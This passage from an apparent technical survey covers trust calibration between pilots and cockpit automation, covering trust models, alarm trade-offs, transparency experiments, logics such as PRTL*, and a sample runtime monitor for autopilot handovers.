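The values of a, b and the constant differ between the two equations, so trust can fall faster than it rises. Williams and colleagues used data from 51 participants to fit the model to individuals, to groups of people who responded alike, and to everyone together. They suggest that the group version could track a supervisor's trust with few questions, since a new supervisor would only have to be matched with a group. They did not use the model to guide a real mission.

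*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that does compare trust with capability while people are using an AI aid. In one session, a person without legal training worked on a legal task:

| Moment | Person's trust | System's trustworthiness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| The system gets worse | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| The person reports higher trust | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |

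At the second moment, calibration improved only because the system had become bad enough to warrant the person's low trust, not because the person had learned anything. Across 144 recorded steps, people's trust changed little when the system got worse. The differences also depend on treating questionnaire and benchmark scores as points on the same scale.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A warning system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. These failures affect two behaviours: *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which here means carrying on when it is silent.

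The earlier example of a handover monitor shows why an operator might treat a monitor's alarms and its silence differently. Only about 2 percent of the alarms were true, but the silence was right in 94,905 of 94,910 cases. A pilot with calibrated trust would be very confident in the silence and have little confidence in an alarm, although even a 2 percent chance of an unsafe handover may justify a quick check.

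Designers could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose this lowers the share of unsafe handovers it detects from 95 to 60 percent, and the share of safe ones that set off a false alarm from 5 to 0.1 percent. About 38 percent of its alarms would then be true, so pilots would have more reason to comply. But in every 100,000 handovers, the monitor would miss 40 unsafe ones instead of 5.

Lee and See report an experiment by Meyer in which people were more cautious with automation that signals danger than with automation that signals normal operation. They also cite evidence that more urgent warnings increase compliance even when many are false.

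A single trust score does not show these differences. Guo and Yang's model counts false alarms and misses as the same kind of failure, although the drones in their data produced both.

### Transparency and checking

Explanations can also change trust. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, using a NASA program that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots worked at a simulated ground station. In each of six scenarios, they had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure.

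The program always displayed a recommended runway. In some scenarios it also showed the probability of landing successfully at the first attempt, and in others it showed both that probability and the reasons behind it. The best option had a success probability of at least 80 percent for half of the aircraft and between 40 and 65 percent for the rest.

Pilots' ratings of trust rose with each level of explanation. They looked up the underlying weather reports or approach charts for 62 to 65 percent of the recommendations without an explanation, but for only 28 to 44 percent of those with one. Whether they looked for alternatives depended on the risk:

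| Share of cases in which pilots looked at other airports | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The pilots seem to have accepted the program's risk estimate but not that it had found the best airport. A single score for trust in the program would miss that distinction. Listing the reasons made little difference to these behaviours once pilots could see the probability.

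The abstract links transparency to more agreement with the recommendations, but the effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was high throughout, between 73 and 95 percent.

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) recommends calibrating trust instead of only trying to increase it. The NASA experiment can't show whether trust became better calibrated or only higher, because the recommended airport was always the best one according to the program's own risk calculation. Fewer checks saved time in this experiment, but they could have let a wrong recommendation go unnoticed.

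### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiology

Researchers measure trust by asking people, by observing what they do or by recording bodily signals.

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, but frequent questions interrupt the work, and the answers are often too general. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still uses one overall score, whereas calibration compares trust with capability under particular conditions. For example, a pilot's rating of five out of seven for the autopilot doesn't show whether the pilot expects it to level off in the present mode.

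Behaviour is easier to record continuously. However, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how many times people follow the AI's advice. A study that does this can't detect when the two differ.

Some pilots use automation they don't trust. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline. One wrote, "I use automation but I don't trust it." Another assumed that every altitude capture would fail. These pilots leave the autopilot on and watch it closely, so whether it is on is weak evidence of how much they trust it.

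Pilots may also switch off an autopilot they trust because they want to keep up their flying skills. In the same survey, 85.3 percent of pilots flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, and many worried about losing those skills.

Workload can increase or decrease reliance on automation. A pilot dealing with a fire may have to leave the autopilot on despite distrusting it. Some of the pilots Bhana studied disconnect the autopilot when programming it becomes too demanding.

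How often a pilot checks the automation is a better clue to trust, since people tend to watch automation more when they trust it less. But how often they check also depends on workload. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch the automation noticed almost all of its failures, while people who had other tasks noticed fewer. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern.

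Questionnaires can even predict the opposite of how people behave. In one of these experiments, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent.

Researchers can also estimate trust from physiological signals, without asking the operator. Guo and Yang mention programs that classify trust from brain activity and skin conductance, and others that use eye movements, such as how long people look at one point. They object that the sensors can be intrusive and the signals noisy. Such programs also have to learn from examples already labelled as trust or distrust. If the labels come from questionnaires, the program's output has the same weaknesses as the questionnaires and can't be used to decide between ratings and behaviour when the two disagree.

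Four hypothetical pilots show how the measures can diverge:

| Pilot | Trust rating | Autopilot | Checks of the instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the autopilot and attends to other tasks | High | On | Few |
| Distrusts it but is busy with an emergency | Low | On | Few |
| Distrusts it and has time to watch it | Low | On | Many |
| Trusts it but flies by hand for practice | High | Off | Many |

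A monitor that records only the autopilot's status and the pilot's gaze can't distinguish a pilot who trusts the autopilot and is attending to other tasks from one who distrusts it but is busy with an emergency. Data on workload, such as open checklists and active warnings, could separate the two cases. The distinction matters because a reminder of the autopilot's limits might help the first pilot, but would only give the second, who is already overloaded, something else to read.

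## Logics for stating properties of trust

Before a monitor can check a pilot's trust, someone has to specify it. "The pilot trusts the autopilot to complete this approach" names a truster (the pilot), a trustee (the autopilot) and a task (completing this approach). A precise specification also needs a degree and a time, because the pilot may trust the autopilot enough to read a checklist while it flies but not enough to stop watching the altitude, and a warning at 1,000 feet can change how much the pilot trusts it.

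A single trust score, such as 0.8, records only how much an operator trusts a system. The same score could describe a pilot who trusts the autopilot to hold a course but not to land, or one who trusted it fully until a minute ago. For this reason, *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the user's belief that the system will be helpful and safe in a particular scenario. The paper also stresses that trust changes over time.

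Logics of trust differ in how many of these parts they keep. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (Pezlar, 2026) uses a one-place operator, where Tφ means "φ is trusted" and φ is what a program should do. The formula contains the task but no truster, degree or time. The logic's rules let people trust whatever someone has verified, but a trusted program can still fail. Pezlar mentions that Singh uses a four-place trust operator.

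### Games with goals and intentions

In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) developed probabilistic rational temporal logic (PRTL\*), which covers all five parts. Feng presents it as a possible bridge between two kinds of operator model: cognitive architectures, which are too complex to verify, and state machines, which leave out too much about people.

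The logic describes *stochastic multiplayer games*. A game has a finite set of states and several agents, which can be people, robots or components. In each state, every agent chooses an action, and these actions together determine the probability of each next state.

Each agent also has goals and an intention. A goal is a lasting attitude, such as avoiding risk. An intention is the plan the agent is currently committed to, and it determines what the agent does. An autopilot's active mode is the natural counterpart of an intention. An agent's *legal* intentions are those it could adopt in the current state. Its *possible* intentions are those it might actually adopt, given everything that has happened so far.

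Agents can usually see what others do, but not their goals or intentions. A *preference function* gives the probability that one agent assigns to each goal or intention another agent might adopt. These probabilities may come from experience or social norms, and an agent without any information can treat all the options as equally likely. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible history of the game is, given its preference functions and observations. The monitor estimates a hidden state in the same way, but here the result represents the opinion of an agent inside the model.

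### The operators in words

PRTL\* builds formulas from basic statements about the current state, using "not", "or" and the operators below. Huang and colleagues write the agents and limits as subscripts and superscripts, but this report puts them in brackets.

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| next ψ | ψ holds at the next step |
| χ until ψ | ψ holds now or later, and χ holds at every step before that |
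| on every path ψ | ψ holds however the game continues |
| P(≥ q) ψ | The probability of ψ is at least q |
| G(A) φ | φ holds whichever of its possible goals A adopts |
| I(A) φ | φ holds whichever of its possible intentions A adopts |
| C(A) φ | A has a legal intention that makes φ true |
| B(A, ≥ q) ψ | A believes ψ with a probability of at least q |
| CT(A, B, ≥ q) ψ | A trusts, to a degree of at least q, that B is *able* to bring about ψ (competence trust) |
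| DT(A, B, ≥ q) ψ | A trusts, to a degree of at least q, that B is *willing* to bring about ψ (disposition trust) |
| ST(A, B, ≥ q) ψ | In A's view, B's choice of intention decides whether the probability of ψ reaches q (strong dependence) |
| WT(A, B, ≥) ψ | A expects at least as good a chance of ψ from B's likely intentions as from the best of A's own (weak dependence) |

"Always" and "eventually" can be defined from "until". The limit can be an upper bound as well as a lower one. Logical operators can also be nested. The formula B(Bob, ≥ 0.7) DT(Alice, Bob, ≥ 0.5) ψ means that Bob believes, with a probability of at least 70 percent, that Alice's trust in his willingness to do ψ is at least 50 percent. An automated copilot could use such a formula to reason about how much the pilot trusts it.

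The degree of trust is an average over all the histories that A cannot rule out:

degree = Σₕ (A's belief that the history is h) · V(h)

For competence trust, V(h) is the probability of ψ after history h if B adopts the best of its legal intentions, and for disposition trust, it is the probability if B adopts the worst of its possible intentions. Belief uses the probability of ψ with every agent's intentions unchanged. If the formula sets an upper limit on the probability, competence trust uses the worst of the legal intentions and disposition trust uses the best of the possible ones.

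### The investment game

Huang and colleagues illustrate the logic with an investment game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn their combined 15 dollars into 40. He then either splits the 40 dollars equally or keeps it all. If both care only about money, Bob will keep it all, so Alice does better not to invest.

In the PRTL\* version, Alice's goal is either active or passive. She invests with a probability of 90 percent if she is active and 30 percent if she is passive. Bob is either an investor, who thinks of future deals, or an opportunist. An opportunist always keeps the money, while an investor shares it if he believes it is more than 70 percent likely that Alice is active.

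Bob can't see Alice's goal, but his preference function gives a probability of 2/3 that she is active. When she invests, he updates this figure:

(2/3 · 0.9) / (2/3 · 0.9 + 1/3 · 0.3) = 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7

This is about 86 percent, so Bob shares if he is an investor.

Alice has no idea which kind of person Bob is, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. She also thinks that an investor would share with a probability of only 3/4, because she doesn't know his rule. After she has invested, the logic gives three different answers about whether he will share:

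| | Alice's belief that Bob is this kind of person | Probability of sharing with his best legal intention | Probability of sharing with his worst possible intention | Probability of sharing that Alice expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | **Competence trust: 1** | **Disposition trust: 1/2** | **Belief: 3/8** |

Alice is certain that Bob can share, since nothing prevents him. She is much less sure that he will.

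Oddly, Alice's trust in Bob's willingness is higher than her belief that he will share. This happens because disposition trust uses Bob's real possible intentions, which Alice can't observe, while belief uses her expectations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic and describe an alternative that uses Alice's preference function instead. In this game the alternative gives a disposition trust of 3/8, the same as her belief.

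Suppose a pilot has read the label and knows that rate mode is active, but wrongly thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the autopilot will level off. The original definition puts this pilot's trust in a level-off at 0, because the real autopilot will not level off. The alternative puts it at 0.9, the figure a monitor would need. Even then, the modeller would have to list levelling off as a legal intention in rate mode, because a preference function can't give weight to an illegal intention.

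### A property for the cockpit

Let "complete" mean that the autopilot lands the aircraft within the next five minutes. A requirement against overtrust could then be:

on every path, always (DT(pilot, autopilot, ≥ 0.9) complete → P(≥ 0.9) complete)

The formula means that, at every moment, if the pilot trusts the autopilot to complete the approach to a degree of at least 90 percent, the probability that the autopilot will complete it is at least 90 percent. This requirement allows any amount of distrust. The truster, trustee, task and degree appear in the formula, and the time is the moment when the monitor or checker evaluates it.

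Here is an example with invented numbers. The pilot is 95 percent sure that the receiver for the landing signal works. The autopilot completes 98 percent of approaches when the receiver works and none when it doesn't. The pilot's trust is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. If the receiver has in fact failed, the probability of completing the approach is 0, which violates the requirement.

Design documents can supply the autopilot's modes and the rules for changing between them, and reliability records can supply the failure rates. The pilot's side of the model needs other data:

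- what the pilot notices, which requires eye tracking or simulator experiments;
- the preference function, meaning which modes the pilot expects the autopilot to choose;
- the level of trust at which the pilot changes intention, for example by disconnecting the autopilot. Bob's limit of 70 percent in the game is simply a number that Huang and colleagues chose.

They suggest that "trust sensors", which infer trust from physiological signals, could provide preferences and help to validate a model.

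PRTL\* also assumes that agents remember everything they have observed and that they all use the same, correct probabilities for physical events. Both assumptions need checking against real pilots. Because these probabilities are shared and correct, a designer can represent a pilot who underestimates how often a sensor fails only by treating the sensor as an agent and its failure as a change of goal. This works mathematically but is an awkward way to model a physical fault such as a blocked tube.

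### Why history makes the problem undecidable

Model checking a PRTL\* formula means deciding whether it is true in every initial state of a given model. Huang and colleagues proved that no program can do this for all models and formulas. This is because beliefs, and therefore trust, depend on the whole history of observations.

The searches for mode confusion ended because an autopilot and a mental model have only finitely many pairs of states, but degrees of belief may never repeat. Suppose an autopilot is either sound and succeeds at 90 percent of manoeuvres, or faulty and succeeds at 50 percent. A pilot who starts undecided will be 64 percent sure that it is sound after one success, 76 percent after two and 85 percent after three. Every further success produces a new degree of belief, so a search that stops only when states repeat would never end.

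That alone doesn't prove the problem undecidable, because a cleverer method might exist. The proof uses *probabilistic automata*, machines that read a sequence of letters and move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on each letter. It was already known that no program can decide, for every such machine, whether some sequence gives it a probability of at least ε of ending in a "final" state. Huang and colleagues build a game in which an agent sees the letters but not the state of the machine. After any sequence, the agent's belief that the state is final equals the machine's probability of being in a final state. A program that could always check the formula

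on some path, eventually B(agent, ≥ ε) final

would therefore solve the unsolvable problem about automata. A single agent with a single belief operator is enough to cause the difficulty.

Three restricted versions of the logic avoid it:

| Version | Main restrictions | Difficulty of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL\* (bounded) | No "until" or "always"; every "next" comes directly after a probability or path operator; limited nesting of belief and trust | At least as hard as any problem in PSPACE; solvable in exponential time |
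| PRTL\*₁ | "Until" and "always" allowed, but only one agent's beliefs and trust, without nesting, and not inside a probability operator; beliefs and trust don't affect goals or intentions; their verdicts depend only on which states the agent considers possible | PSPACE-complete |
| PQRTL\*₁ | Only formulas of the type "whenever ψ holds, there is a given probability that A will eventually be certain of ψ, or fully trust B to do it"; once ψ holds, it holds forever | Polynomial time |

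PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, although the known methods for the hardest of them take exponential time. In the bounded version, a formula covers only a fixed number of future steps, so the program can store every relevant history. PRTL\*₁ instead limits the influence of history by requiring the same verdict whenever the agent considers the same states possible, regardless of how likely each state is.

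The property against overtrust doesn't fit any of the three as written. It contains "always", which the bounded version excludes. PRTL\*₁ allows "always", but can't distinguish a pilot who is 95 percent sure of the receiver from one who is 50 percent sure, since both consider a failure possible. Huang and colleagues note that the bounded version can be extended to formulas with deadlines, so a designer could check the property over a fixed number of steps.

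The polynomial version can express the useful requirement that if the airspeed data are permanently lost, there is at least a 99 percent probability that the pilot will eventually be certain of the loss. However, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a pilot who becomes certain far too late would still satisfy it.

Undecidability is less of an obstacle for a monitor than for a design-time check, because a monitor follows one run, whose history is finite at every moment. The monitor can update the beliefs step by step with a formula from Huang and colleagues, although it still needs the model.

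They also suggest letting agents forget. People remember recent events better than old ones, and if the model discards sufficiently old observations, the problem becomes decidable. Their theory is for use at design time, and they left implementing a PRTL\* checker for future work.

### Does trust respond to evidence?

A specification may require trust to stay above some level. A pilot who goes on trusting a broken instrument satisfies it, while one who rightly stops trusting the instrument violates it. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, argues that verification should instead examine how trust changes, and sketches a Trust Evolution Temporal Logic for the purpose. Its central formula is

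always (E(user, evidence) → eventually A(user, evidence, criteria))

E means that the user takes in evidence about the system. A means that the user's trust then changes according to an update rule that meets the stated criteria. In words, whenever users take in relevant evidence, their trust must eventually adapt to it appropriately.

Salehi Fathabadi wants the criteria to require that trust fall after a failure, in proportion to the failure's seriousness, and recover after consistently good performance. Trust should also respond to real evidence rather than superficial signals, so that nobody can easily manipulate it. Users with similar experiences should change their trust in similar ways.

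The example concerns automated vehicles at intersections. When a vehicle receives evidence about how well the signals perform, its trust in them must eventually adapt fairly and reliably. The truster is a machine, so a program could read its trust directly. The example is an illustration and has not been implemented or tested. Existing verification tools would need new operators to handle the logic.

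Until someone writes the update rule and the criteria that A depends on, the formula requires only that trust change appropriately, without defining what is appropriate. It also has no deadline, so no finite record could violate it, as with the readback rule for air traffic control. A monitor would need a version with a time limit, such as "within ten seconds".

PRTL\* can also express a simple response of this kind. A designer could require that, within ten seconds of seeing a failure, the pilot no longer trusts the sensor to a degree of 90 percent. Proportional loss is harder to express because it depends on a comparison of trust at two moments, whereas each trust operator in PRTL\* compares trust at one moment with a fixed number.

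### A pilot who keeps trusting a failing sensor

The logics differ in how they handle an airspeed sensor that begins to fail and disagrees with the standby instrument. Suppose the pilot starts out 99 percent sure that the sensor works, and that a working sensor disagrees with the standby instrument in 1 percent of comparisons and a failing one in 90 percent. These figures are invented. By Bayes' rule, the pilot should be 52 percent sure that the sensor works after seeing one disagreement and about 1 percent sure after seeing two.

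One pilot never looks at the standby instrument, and another sees both disagreements but still trusts the sensor. The table compares the overtrust property, rewritten for the sensor, with the trust evolution formula, which now includes a deadline.

| | Overtrust property in PRTL\* | Trust evolution formula |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot misses the disagreements | Violated: trust is 99 percent, but the sensor is failing | Satisfied: the pilot has taken in no evidence |
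| The pilot sees them and keeps trusting the sensor | Satisfied: the calculated trust is about 1 percent | Violated: trust has not adapted in time |

Each formula fails to describe one of the two pilots correctly. PRTL\* calculates how much someone with given expectations *should* trust the sensor after certain observations, so it gives the wrong figure for a pilot who ignores them. It can represent this pilot only as someone who was almost certain from the start that the sensor worked. If the pilot had initially put the chance of a failure at one in a million, two disagreements would still leave them 99 percent sure of the sensor.

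The trust evolution formula detects the stubborn pilot only if the monitor has a separate measurement of the pilot's actual trust, such as a rating or the number of times they check the standby instrument. It would also detect the inattentive pilot if the deadline started when the disagreement appeared on the display. The monitor would then have to distinguish the two cases, because the inattentive pilot needs to see the other instrument, while the stubborn pilot needs a reason to believe it.

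*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) offers another way to describe the inattentive pilot. It labels each belief with the data that inform it and the data the person must trust to hold it. Under one of its axioms, a belief that requires no trust is true, so a false belief about the airspeed must depend on trusted data, in this case the sensor's. The logic can identify the source of the error, but it cannot express degrees of belief.

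### Tools and related logics

Some programs can already check properties of trust, though in simpler logics than PRTL\*. Drawel, Bentahar and Qu (2020), in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time*, added degrees of trust to a temporal logic, built a model checker for it and tested the checker on a health-care scenario. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (2023) models three concepts of trust in Event-B, an established method in which engineers add detail to an abstract model in steps and prove at each step that the model remains correct. The paper bases trust on what an agent can do now rather than on its past record.

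Other researchers use trust to control robots. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for planning a robot's movements to satisfy requirements on both its physical state and the estimated trust of the person working with it. Kwiatkowska, who helped to develop PRTL\*, is a co-author. The method faces a related difficulty, because the trust estimate can take infinitely many values. *Trust-Based Runtime Verification for Multi-Quad-Rotor Motion Planning* is closer to monitoring. It proposes a framework that combines runtime verification with a probabilistic model to infer the trust of a person working with several small drones.

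*A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Costantini and Pitoni, 2026) connects trust to permission to act. The formula trust(K, i, τ) means that a group K assigns agent i the trust level τ, one of five levels from very low to very high. For each action, a policy sets one threshold for acting alone and a lower one for blocking the action. An agent whose level falls between the two has to delegate.

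The formula has no term for the task, so trust in an autopilot would have the same level for cruising and for landing, and only the thresholds would differ. The trust level is also an input to the model. Costantini and Pitoni use a cybersecurity scenario to explain what should follow from a given level, but a monitor would still have to obtain that level from evidence.

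## From a specification to a monitor that acts

In both hypothetical descents of flight AZA545, the automation hands over control at flight level 135 with the autopilot in rate mode, which will not level the aircraft off at flight level 120. Only one of the two pilots has read the mode label. To treat them differently, a monitor needs a precise requirement, an estimate of the pilot's belief, a program that runs on board, and a useful response when it finds that the requirement is violated.

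### From English to a formula

In English, the requirement could be: "When the automation asks to hand over, it must become at least 95 percent likely within ten seconds that the pilot has the right mode in mind. The automation must not hand over before then."

The deadline depends on the flight. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft reaches flight level 120 one minute after the request, so a ten-second wait leaves fifty seconds to level off.

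Let "right" mean that the pilot's belief matches the autopilot's mode:

right = (rate and B(rate)) or (capture and B(capture))

With Prₘ for the monitor's estimate, the requirement becomes two formulas:

always (transfer → Prₘ(right) ≥ 0.95)

always (request → eventually, within 10 seconds, Prₘ(right) ≥ 0.95)

The threshold reflects a judgement about how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Alves and colleagues describe a method by Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman for choosing between a person and a machine. The method weights the harm or benefit of each outcome by its probability. It sets the threshold at 95 percent if handing over to a misinformed pilot is 19 times as harmful as delaying an informed one. If the automation is about to fail and a delay would be just as harmful, the threshold drops to 50 percent.

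Software can do part of the translation. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA toolchain for ICAROUS, software that flies unmanned aircraft without constant supervision. An engineer writes a requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English. One program translates it into past-time temporal logic, another turns the formula into a monitor in the language Copilot, and Copilot generates C code. The project was still in progress in 2020.

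FRETISH accepts any variable name, so an engineer can write "pilot_has_right_mode" as easily as "altitude". But the monitor works only if every variable corresponds to a signal in the aircraft. Another program has to produce the signal for the pilot's belief.

### The monitor as data streams

Copilot and RTLola are stream-based languages, where a stream is a sequence of values over time. Input streams carry data from the aircraft, and an equation defines each output stream from other streams and their earlier values. In RTLola, a trigger sends a message when its condition is true.

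The monitor below uses a simplified RTLola notation and runs every two seconds, starting at the request. The stream `wrong` is the estimated probability that the pilot has the wrong mode in mind. The expression `wrong[-1, 1.0]` means the previous value of `wrong`, or 1.0 if there is none.

```
input request, transfer, confirmed : Bool
input start : Float64

output old     := 0.70 * wrong[-1, 1.0]
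output wrong   := if request then start
                  else if confirmed
                  then 0.03*old / (0.03*old + 0.40*(1.0-old))
                  else 0.97*old / (0.97*old + 0.60*(1.0-old))
output ready   := wrong <= 0.05
output pending := !ready and (request or pending[-1, false])
output seconds := if request then 0 else seconds[-1, 0] + 2

trigger transfer and !ready           "Pilot not ready"
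trigger pending and seconds >= 10     "Deadline missed"
```

The value `start` is the estimate at the moment of the request. With the eye-tracker figures used earlier, it is 3 percent if the tracker recorded a glance at the label and 61 percent if it didn't. If the pilot isn't ready, the cockpit display shows that rate mode will not level off, and a voice asks what the autopilot will do at flight level 120.

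The other numbers are invented. In each two-second step, 30 percent of misinformed pilots take in the message, so `old` is 0.70 times the previous estimate. An informed pilot gives the correct answer in 40 percent of steps, and a misinformed pilot does so by luck or habit in 3 percent. The two long expressions use Bayes' rule to update the estimate after an answer and after silence.

The table shows the estimated probability that the pilot has the right mode in mind, with the verdict on the deadline formula:

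| Seconds after the request | Pilot who read the label | Pilot who missed it and answers after six seconds | Pilot who missed it and stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97%: true, hand over | 39%: inconclusive | 39%: inconclusive |
| 2 | | 45%: inconclusive | 45%: inconclusive |
| 4 | | 50%: inconclusive | 50%: inconclusive |
| 6 | | 96%: true, hand over | 53%: inconclusive |
| 8 | | | 56%: inconclusive |
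| 10 | | | 58%: false |

"True" here applies only to this request, since a later one could still violate the formula. If the silent pilot never answered, the estimate would level out just below 70 percent, so waiting longer wouldn't help.

### What can run on board

An on-board monitor must finish each step in time without running out of memory. Past-time operators make this easy. The formula "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the formula was true one step ago, so the monitor has to remember only one truth value. A deadline needs a counter, and an estimate over n hidden states needs n numbers and roughly n² multiplications per step.

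Goodloe reports that every Copilot specification compiles to a program that runs in constant time and memory. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues explain that Lola, the language from which RTLola developed, needs constant memory as long as no stream looks ahead without limit.

Some ordinary statistics take more memory to monitor than others. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues point out in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that a monitor can compute an average over a time window from partial results, but must store every value to compute a median. A monitor therefore needs less memory to track a pilot's average reaction time than to track the median. They also warn that memory use has no limit if every new waypoint starts its own timer. The same would apply if every unanswered alert started a timer, unless the designer capped the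 number of timers.

| What the specification contains | Can it run on board? |
|---|---|
| "Previously", "since", deadlines, averages | Yes, in fixed time and memory |
| The monitor's estimate over a few hidden states | Yes, with probabilities measured beforehand |
| What the display lets the pilot know, or how strongly it supports a statement | Yes, with a model or lookup table prepared before the flight |
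| The probability of a violation within a set number of steps | Yes, with a value computed beforehand for each hidden state |
| The pilot's own degree of belief | Only in simplified form |
| The trust operators of PRTL\* | Not yet; its designers left a checker for future work |
| "Always eventually", without a deadline | No; the verdict stays inconclusive for as long as the flight lasts |

The pilot's degree of belief is hard to estimate because the monitor can't detect what the pilot has seen. If the pilot may have read or missed each of 20 messages, there are about a million possible histories, and each can lead to a different degree of belief. A designer can simplify this to three hidden states, such as "sure of rate mode", "unsure" and "sure of capture mode".

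R2U2, a monitor first designed for an electric NASA aircraft, already combines the two kinds of calculation. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues describe how it passes the verdicts of temporal formulas to a Bayesian network, which estimates hidden conditions from them. Both parts run on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The network diagnoses the health of the aircraft, but a handover monitor could use the same structure to assess the pilot.

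### Human-state properties in the hierarchy

The published hierarchy of monitoring properties doesn't need a sixth level for the pilot. Properties of the pilot fit into the existing five:

| Level | Published example | Possible counterpart for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The lidar produces a value every second | The eye tracker produces a valid gaze position every second |
| System | Lidar and camera data arrive within 100 milliseconds of each other | The eye tracker and a head camera agree on where the pilot is looking |
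| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second | At a handover, the pilot's belief about the mode matches the autopilot's mode |
| Mission | The aircraft reaches each new waypoint within its time limit | The pilot is alert enough for the rest of the flight |
| Operation | The battery still allows at least two contingency plans | At least two contingency plans remain, counting only those the pilot can carry out |

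The handover property belongs at the aircraft level because that level compares the outputs of different systems. It depends on the levels below, since an estimate of what the pilot believes is useless if the eye tracker is no longer tracking the pilot's eyes. It also affects the operation level, because if every contingency plan relies on the pilot taking over, the aircraft has no usable plan when the pilot cannot.

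### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to show the missing information, which works only if the monitor can identify which fact is missing. An estimate of the pilot's belief about the mode gives the display something specific to show, but a detector that only reports high stress does not.

Asking for confirmation also produces new evidence. Cleland-Huang and colleagues use this pattern for drones that search for people in a river. When a drone detects something but its vision is unreliable, it asks a person to confirm the sighting. If nobody answers in time, the system logs the failure and responsibility returns to the drone. An autopilot can take back responsibility in this way only if it can still fly the aircraft, which it can't if it requested the handover because it had reached its limits.

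Delaying the handover gives the pilot time to catch up. Alves and colleagues describe a pilot who is away from the flight deck when air traffic control orders a climb. The pilot returns, sees the aircraft climbing and asks for control in order to descend again. They want the automation to recognise that the pilot missed the instruction, withhold control until it has briefed the pilot, and agree on the next steps. The risk is that the automation may be wrong and withhold control from a pilot who is right.

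Keeping control for longer raises the question of who has the final say. Alves and colleagues argue that designers must settle this in advance. They also argue that a system can't both lock out an incapacitated or malicious pilot and let the crew override every system failure, though both abilities are commonly wanted.

Divided authority between a person and a machine can be fatal. On an approach to Nagoya in 1994, a crew accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The first officer pushed the nose down while the automation worked to raise it, and the aircraft stalled. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest resolving such conflicts by restricting the machine's autonomy until the person restores it. However, this would give the pilot control even when the monitor has flagged that the pilot may misunderstand the situation.

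The last option is a safe state, but not every machine has one. An aeroplane in flight can't stop, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

Schirmer describes a safe state for DLR's ALAADy project, which studied large cargo drones. When a drone crosses its outer boundary, a monitor ends the flight. In the gyrocopter version, the engine cuts out and the aircraft sinks on its freely spinning rotor. In simulations with strong wind, some aircraft drifted beyond the 1,200-metre safety buffer as they descended. Ending the flight this way is acceptable because nobody is on board and the route avoids populated areas, so it would not suit an airliner.

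### When the fallback is the pilot

Goodloe calls deciding what to do after a violation one of the thorniest problems in the field. Engineers have to show that the response is safe from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. Goodloe adds that in many domains this may be as hard as building the autonomous function itself.

Many designs rely on a person at this point. In Dutle and colleagues' project, the monitor alerts the operator to a violation, and the operator can then return the aircraft to a safe state. One of the two recovery functions in ALAADy lets a safety pilot take over. This makes sense when the monitor has found a fault in the machine, but if it has found that the pilot is misinformed, the same design would rely on the misinformed pilot to respond.

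*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that human intervention gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act. A handover monitor therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same pilot, such as a second pilot, a pilot on the ground, or simple automation that holds a safe altitude for a few minutes. On AZA545, the autopilot could return to capture mode and level off at 120 while the pilot catches up. If the automation has failed and there is no second pilot, the monitor can only make the pilot's task easier, for example by displaying the most urgent fact and silencing less important messages.

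### Alerts that change the estimate

An alert about a missed label is meant to change the pilot's belief, so the monitor has to include the alert's effect in its calculation. The factor of 0.70 in the example does this. But if a designer includes this expected effect and forgets to count silence as evidence, the estimated probability that the pilot has the right mode in mind would pass 95 percent after 16 seconds without any response from the pilot, who could be unconscious. A safer specification also requires a correct answer from the pilot after the alert.

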